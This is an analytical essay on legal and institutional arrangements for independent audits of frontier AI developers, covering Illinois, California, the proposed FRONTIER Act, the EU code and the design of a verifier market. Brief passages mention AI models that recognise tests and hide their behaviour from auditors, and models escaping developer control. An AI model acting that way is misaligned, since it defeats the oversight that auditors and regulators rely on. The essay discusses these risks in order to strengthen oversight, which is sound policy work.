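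On this evidence, being a public body has made AISI easier to question but has done little to expose its technical judgements to people who could challenge them. AISI published the most useful disclosures voluntarily. A future director could be less open, and without a legal duty to report such incidents, outsiders might never learn of them.

The government said in October it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans included no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also warned that a reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack. Such a narrow duty would not cover AISI's July test either.

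In Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates aircraft accidents independently of the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates the industry, and can examine the regulator's decisions as well as the airline's. A similar body for AI incidents could ask who at AISI approved open internet access and publish the answer without AISI's permission.

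## New laws and standards for auditors of frontier AI

Some American legislatures are writing rules for the outside auditors who check AI developers before a failure occurs. These auditors have so far needed a developer's invitation, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) points out that the accord AI executives signed at the White House in September is voluntary. Illinois has now made an annual audit compulsory, California has decided who may sell AI audits, and a bill in Congress would license private verifiers. All three use words that somebody will have to interpret, such as "substantially", "relevant" and "acceptable".

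### Substantial compliance in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of AI models. From January 1, 2028, a developer must hire an independent auditor every year if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million and it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

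Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks and describes any "material deviations". That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework, so the audit is a compliance review with legal force.

Suppose Larkfield is large enough for the act to apply. Its biology tests finished two days late, and nobody repeated the hacking tests after the last round of training. One auditor could report the missing tests as a material deviation by a developer that had otherwise substantially complied, much like a qualified opinion. Another could conclude that a developer that did not test the model it released had not substantially complied, which is closer to an adverse opinion. Both conclusions are possible because the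 act doesn't define "material deviation" or "substantial compliance", or specify whether one material deviation rules out substantial compliance.

The act requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. Larkfield's framework doesn't mention internal use, so it would break the law. The auditor previously had to decide this matter without a rule, but under the act would not have to justify looking at the three months before release.

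The legislature decided what counts as a catastrophe but let developers decide how much risk to accept. The act covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each developer sets its own thresholds for when a model could pose such a risk. If Larkfield chose lax thresholds and followed them, it could receive a clean report.

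Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing that phrase refers to written rules, but frontier AI has no equivalent, so auditors will have to choose which practices to follow. The act also doesn't specify whether audits must provide reasonable or limited assurance. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence". In practice the developer will judge this first, because the audit clause doesn't make any state body responsible for approving auditors.

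Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other, which the act does not define. A shareholding surely counts. It is less clear whether the rule would exclude a firm like Faculty, whose parent company is a commercial partner of Anthropic.

### Who receives the full Illinois report

Law firms' summaries differ on how much of the audit report the state will see. Cooley writes that the developer must give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and does not mention redactions. DLA Piper writes that the agency and attorney general receive a redacted version and that no state body has an explicit right to the full report.

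The engrossed bill supports DLA Piper's reading. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the redacted report to both offices. Either office can request access to the report, but only "with redactions". The developer keeps the unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

A later clause exempts from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general, but it doesn't require anyone to give them one. The legislature evidently expected that the state might sometimes hold such a report, perhaps because a developer volunteered it or the attorney general obtained it during an investigation.

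State officials will therefore normally read the same text as the public. If Larkfield redacted a passage about its missing hacking tests by calling it a trade secret, the attorney general would see Larkfield's justification for the redaction but not the passage. The auditor would know what the passage said, but the act gives the auditor no way to challenge the redaction.

The developer may also restrict how auditors take notes, copy documents or keep them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a stolen file could reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards. But an auditor that leaves its notes on the developer's premises may have no file to show an inspector.

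### California decides who may audit

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on September 9 that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. According to an account on Mondaq, the first, AB 1405, will require anyone who offers or conducts a "covered" AI audit in California to register with the state's Government Operations Agency from January 2029. An audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires would probably be covered, but a test of a model's hacking skills for the developer's own information probably would not.

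Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not take on an audit if they have an interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity", and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. The ban on evaluating their own work could affect this small field, where the same groups advise developers and assess them. For example, SecureBio helped OpenAI improve its tests of gpt-oss, so it might be unable to conduct a covered audit of those tests. The law also bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

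The second law creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditor called an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government has approved to assess AI systems. Under the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency can designate an auditor as an IVO if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI and in "identifying the metrics and methodologies" for doing so. The IVO therefore proposes its own measures, and the agency decides whether to trust an organisation that uses them. The statute does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

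The agency must write criteria for suspending or removing an IVO. It has to consider missing records, conflicts of interest, and conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. It must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

A developer's main legal incentive to hire an IVO is a clause about lawsuits over harm from an AI system. In these lawsuits, an audit performed to one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a judge or jury must decide how much weight to give it. The clause helps most if courts look closely at the audit. If they gave every audit the same weight, a developer could get the same legal benefit from a lenient auditor as from a strict one.

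On September 18 Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027. Mondaq's account gives two dates for opening the register of auditors, May 1 and December 1, 2027. In the order, Newsom also told the agency to recommend by mid-November 2026 whether IVOs should work inside frontier developers and check their frameworks and risk assessments, and whether the state should verify a "kill switch" for shutting models down.

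Embedding IVOs would give them better evidence, but Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluation on a developer's terms can become normal before lawmakers have designed anything better. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in who gets this work. Their warning still fits OpenAI's November agreements. A state could avoid repeating those agreements if it, rather than the developer, set the terms of entry.

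### What "acceptable" means in the federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit of developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. As in Illinois, the auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied", in this case with its own framework. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. The bill separates compliance from adequacy much as Homewood and colleagues do.

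The IVO's benchmark is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of each. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* shortens the benchmark to acceptable levels of catastrophic risk, which leaves out mitigation.

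Suppose an IVO expects Larkfield's model to produce benefits worth $8 billion, but fears one kind of attack that would kill 50,000 people. If it values each life at $10 million, the loss would be $500 billion. With a 1% chance of the attack, the expected loss is $5 billion and the benefits outweigh it, but with a 2% chance the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. METR called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", which is too imprecise to use in this calculation.

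Better evidence could narrow the dispute over 1% or 2%, but other parts of the calculation are value judgements. The bill doesn't specify how the IVO should value a life, whether it should give a catastrophe extra weight beyond its expected cost, or whether benefits to the developer's shareholders count the same as benefits to a hospital. It also sets no ceiling on the risk. If Larkfield's model were worth $80 billion instead of $8 billion, the same calculation would allow a chance of just under 16% that 50,000 people die. American regulators often compare costs and benefits, and a fixed ceiling could block a model that would save more lives than it endangered. But Congress would be leaving a major moral decision to a private firm.

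A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for assessments. Each IVO applying for a licence would have to submit a plan listing its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary could license it only after finding every element of the plan adequate. Federal rules could therefore fix some of the values in advance, and an IVO that ignored them could lose its licence.

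The bill uses the words "professional judgment" for two of the IVO's decisions:

- how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months;
- whether the developer's response to its recommendations is good enough.

For the second decision, the developer has 14 days after receiving a report to explain what it will do, and the IVO has seven days to give an opinion on that response. If the IVO later finds that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. That rule would help when a model changes after an audit, but only if the IVO notices the change.

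Government officials would see far more than in Illinois. The IVO would send each assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and describe any material limit on its access. The Under Secretary and the attorney general could demand the unredacted report and the materials behind it. If an official thinks the public version is too heavily redacted, the Under Secretary could examine the original and rule on the redactions.

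A critical report would still have limited force. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk. Otherwise, developers could be penalized for failures such as refusing access or not responding to a report, but no clause on verification plainly requires them to carry out the IVO's recommendations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to close gaps earlier.

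### Where the federal bill stands

The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. CBS News reported that OpenAI has endorsed the requirement for independent audits but not the whole bill.

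Obernolte's Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting the bill. She may proceed without him, and the new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her November 19 outline would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This power would address much of Fathom's objection.

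The two versions differ most on state law. The original would stop states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic-risk audits, and Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois act among the bill's targets. Her November outline would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but she had not published a revised text by November 26. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, so supporters may have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Illinois's requirement stands until a federal law overrides it.

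### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The European Union relies more on testing than on audits. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have both their own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test for systemic risks.

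The code lets a developer skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Both exceptions are sensible when evaluators are scarce. But the developer is the first to decide whether a model is "similarly safe" and whether a candidate is "adequately qualified", so it has some control over whether an outside test happens.

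These evaluators examine a model but don't give an opinion on whether the company has followed the code. The developer also sets the levels of risk it will accept and explains why, although the Commission can disagree and impose a fine.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Kalkar and colleagues describe another approach in Connecticut, which passed a law in May 2026 for a pilot with up to five IVOs. The state sets the risk standards. The table compares the arrangements.

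| | Who decides what is acceptable | What the outsider decides | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The developer, in its framework | Whether the developer substantially complied | The attorney general, who normally sees only a redacted report |
| California's SB 813 | Nobody in advance | How to measure the risk and what the evidence shows | A court, if someone sues |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Congress sets a test of benefits against risk, and the IVO applies it | Whether safeguards are adequate | The Commerce Department, mainly if the risk is imminent |
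| EU code | The developer, subject to the Commission | What tests of the model show | The Commission |
| Connecticut's pilot | The state | Whether a system meets the state's standards | The state chooses which IVOs take part |

An Illinois auditor's value judgements are the easiest to defend, because the developer has already made most of them. For the same reason, readers will learn the least from its report about whether the developer is safe enough. An IVO under the federal bill would answer that more important question, but it would have to make many of the moral judgements itself.

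Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers should decide which systems need verification and that IVOs should not choose which risks deserve government action. That division is right in principle, because voters can remove lawmakers but not an IVO. But it is harder to apply to frontier AI, where a legislature may not know which dangers to list. Requiring each IVO to state the probabilities and values it used would modestly improve the federal bill. Officials could then correct a value judgement they disagreed with without changing the technical findings.

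### Four levels of assurance

None of the three American texts specifies how much confidence an audit should give. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information comes from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
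| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | The near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Findings across the relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

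METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report looks like AAL-1, because it covered one argument and relied heavily on Anthropic's answers. METR's team inside Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2.

The levels describe confidence in the audit's findings, whether favourable or not. A developer could undergo an AAL-2 audit and receive a damning report, so advertising "audited to AAL-2" would be misleading. The top level also concerns deception by the company, but a model that recognises tests and hides its behaviour could deceive both an honest developer and the auditor. Complete access to the company's records would not necessarily expose this.

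An auditor's conclusions can also go out of date after a single visit. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after a new release or serious incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. The FRONTIER Act similarly provides for six-monthly and supplementary reports. Illinois requires only an annual audit, so a report issued in January could be out of date by February if the company changes its main model.

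### Auditing a part and judging the whole

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company by one part. They divide a developer into digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and argue that risk comes from how these interact.

Suppose an auditor correctly finds that Larkfield's filter blocks 99% of the dangerous requests it screens. If a tenth of all dangerous requests come from staff and partners whose accounts bypass the filter, it blocks only about 89% of the total (0.9 × 0.99). A reader who applies the 99% figure to all of Larkfield's dangerous requests will think 1% get through, when the actual share is about 11%.

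The opposite mistake is to judge an AI service by the company behind it. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to a particular service, in a stated version, for stated users and purposes. They would not let an IVO certify a developer, a family of models or a brand. Otherwise, a hospital might assume that a well-run developer's model was safe for diagnosis when nobody had tested it for that use. They point out that one model might both screen job applicants and draft emails, and that only the screening might need an IVO.

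The two papers recommend different units of analysis because they address different harms. An auditor checking whether a model might escape during training has to examine the developer, since the danger arises before there is a product or a customer. An auditor looking for unfair treatment of job applicants learns more from the employer's own system. Kalkar and colleagues object that present laws concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophes, which is plainly true in Illinois and in the federal bill. But adding everyday uses would require many more auditors, and the same few specialists could not do both jobs.

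### Standards for the auditors themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, published a standard called AEF-1 in late 2025. It sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A small evaluator can cite these conditions when a developer offers too little time or insists on controlling the report. But AEF-1 is voluntary. It also doesn't specify how safe a model should be, so two evaluators could both meet the standard and reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

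Someone still has to write detailed audit standards and check that auditors follow them. Brundage and colleagues want a PCAOB-style inspectorate to do this, set up as a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". Government would have final approval of its standards, which would give them public authority, and the inspectorate could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want a programme that accredits auditors at different levels and in different specialities, so that a firm could qualify to audit cybersecurity without expertise in biological weapons.

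An earlier draft of California's SB 813 included a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law gave the work to the Government Operations Agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know how the systems work, but even though their companies compete, they share an interest in standards that their employers can easily meet.

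The FRONTIER Act would give these jobs to the Under Secretary, who would write the rules, license the IVOs and order repeat assessments, with advice from expert panels. One office can act faster than several, and it would learn from its own inspections which rules were failing. But the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, so a change of administration could alter the standards, the licences and the inspections together. A separate board would offer some protection, although not much if the government can replace its members, as the SEC did at the PCAOB.

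An inspectorate would also need records of the audits it reviews. PCAOB inspectors work from the auditor's file, and the FRONTIER Act would require both the developer and the IVO to keep the materials behind each assessment for at least five years. But for its compliance audits, the same bill would let developers restrict auditors' notes and copies, as Illinois does. A secure archive on the developer's premises could protect secrets while still letting inspectors review the auditor's judgement.

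### The case for a market of verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023. In their scheme, the government chooses the outcomes it wants and requires companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, which compete to find the best way of achieving those outcomes. The government supervises these regulators and can revoke their licences.

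Fathom makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act. AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation, so a testing method written into a statute would soon be out of date. Under the bill, every IVO would work towards the same public goal but could improve its methods without waiting for Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that a market could attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and staff from government institutes, and that each firm would build a track record.

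These are good arguments for letting private bodies choose methods. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers choose the private bodies, but the same arguments support this less well. Firms compete to please whoever hires them, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did even though the regulator could withdraw their certificates.

Keller Scholl, a critic of the idea, points to credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by risk of default. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies. American regulators gave the grades legal force by letting banks and funds treat highly rated bonds as safe, so issuers needed a rating whether or not investors trusted it. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

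The FRONTIER Act would reproduce several of these conditions. It would require the largest developers to buy an assessment but let them pick the assessor, which would hold an official licence. It would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO would face little risk of being sued by victims. Without some protection, however, small nonprofits might refuse the work, because no insurer would cover them for a disaster. Brundage and colleagues suggest narrower protection that depends on following best practice, whereas the bill's basic protection depends on having held a licence at the time.

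Supporters can reply that the bill would require a verifier's licence to be revoked if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That is a stronger threat than rating agencies faced before 2008, but bad verifiers would be hard to identify in time. Bonds default often enough to reveal poor ratings, whereas AI catastrophes should be rare.

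Suppose each client of a careless IVO has a 2% chance of a catastrophe every year, and each client of a careful IVO has a 0.2% chance. If each IVO checks three developers for five years, the careless one has a 74% chance of a clean record (0.98¹⁵) and the careful one has a 97% chance (0.998¹⁵). For an official who at first thought an IVO equally likely to be careful or careless, a clean record would raise confidence that it was careful from 50% to only 57%, so the record would be almost no help in telling the two apart.

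Smaller failures would give officials more evidence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable safety incident, including a model escaping its developer's control, don't require any harm. If one IVO's clients kept reporting such incidents soon after favourable assessments, officials could investigate before anyone died. They could also order a second assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the backchecks in Gujarat. The bill permits these second assessments but doesn't require them for a random sample, so an IVO might reasonably expect never to face one.

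The same commentary takes another provision as a sign that Congress has learnt from finance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the AI industry and whether there were enough of them. These reports could reveal that IVOs had grown too close to the industry, but they would not change any developer's choice of IVO.

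More competition might not help either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, a third large credit rating agency, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As Fitch gained business, its two established rivals gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. The study was not an experiment, so other changes in the market may have contributed. It still gives reason to doubt that many IVOs would be stricter than a few, as long as developers can choose among them.

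The objection is therefore strongest against the developer's power to choose its verifier, and a legislature could remove that power and still use private verifiers. The Under Secretary could assign a licensed IVO to each developer and pay it from a levy on the industry. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate who pays from who evaluates, and they discuss a common fund. Assignment would be difficult at first, because few organisations are qualified and several of them already have close ties to a developer. Even then, officials could choose which IVO repeats another's assessment.
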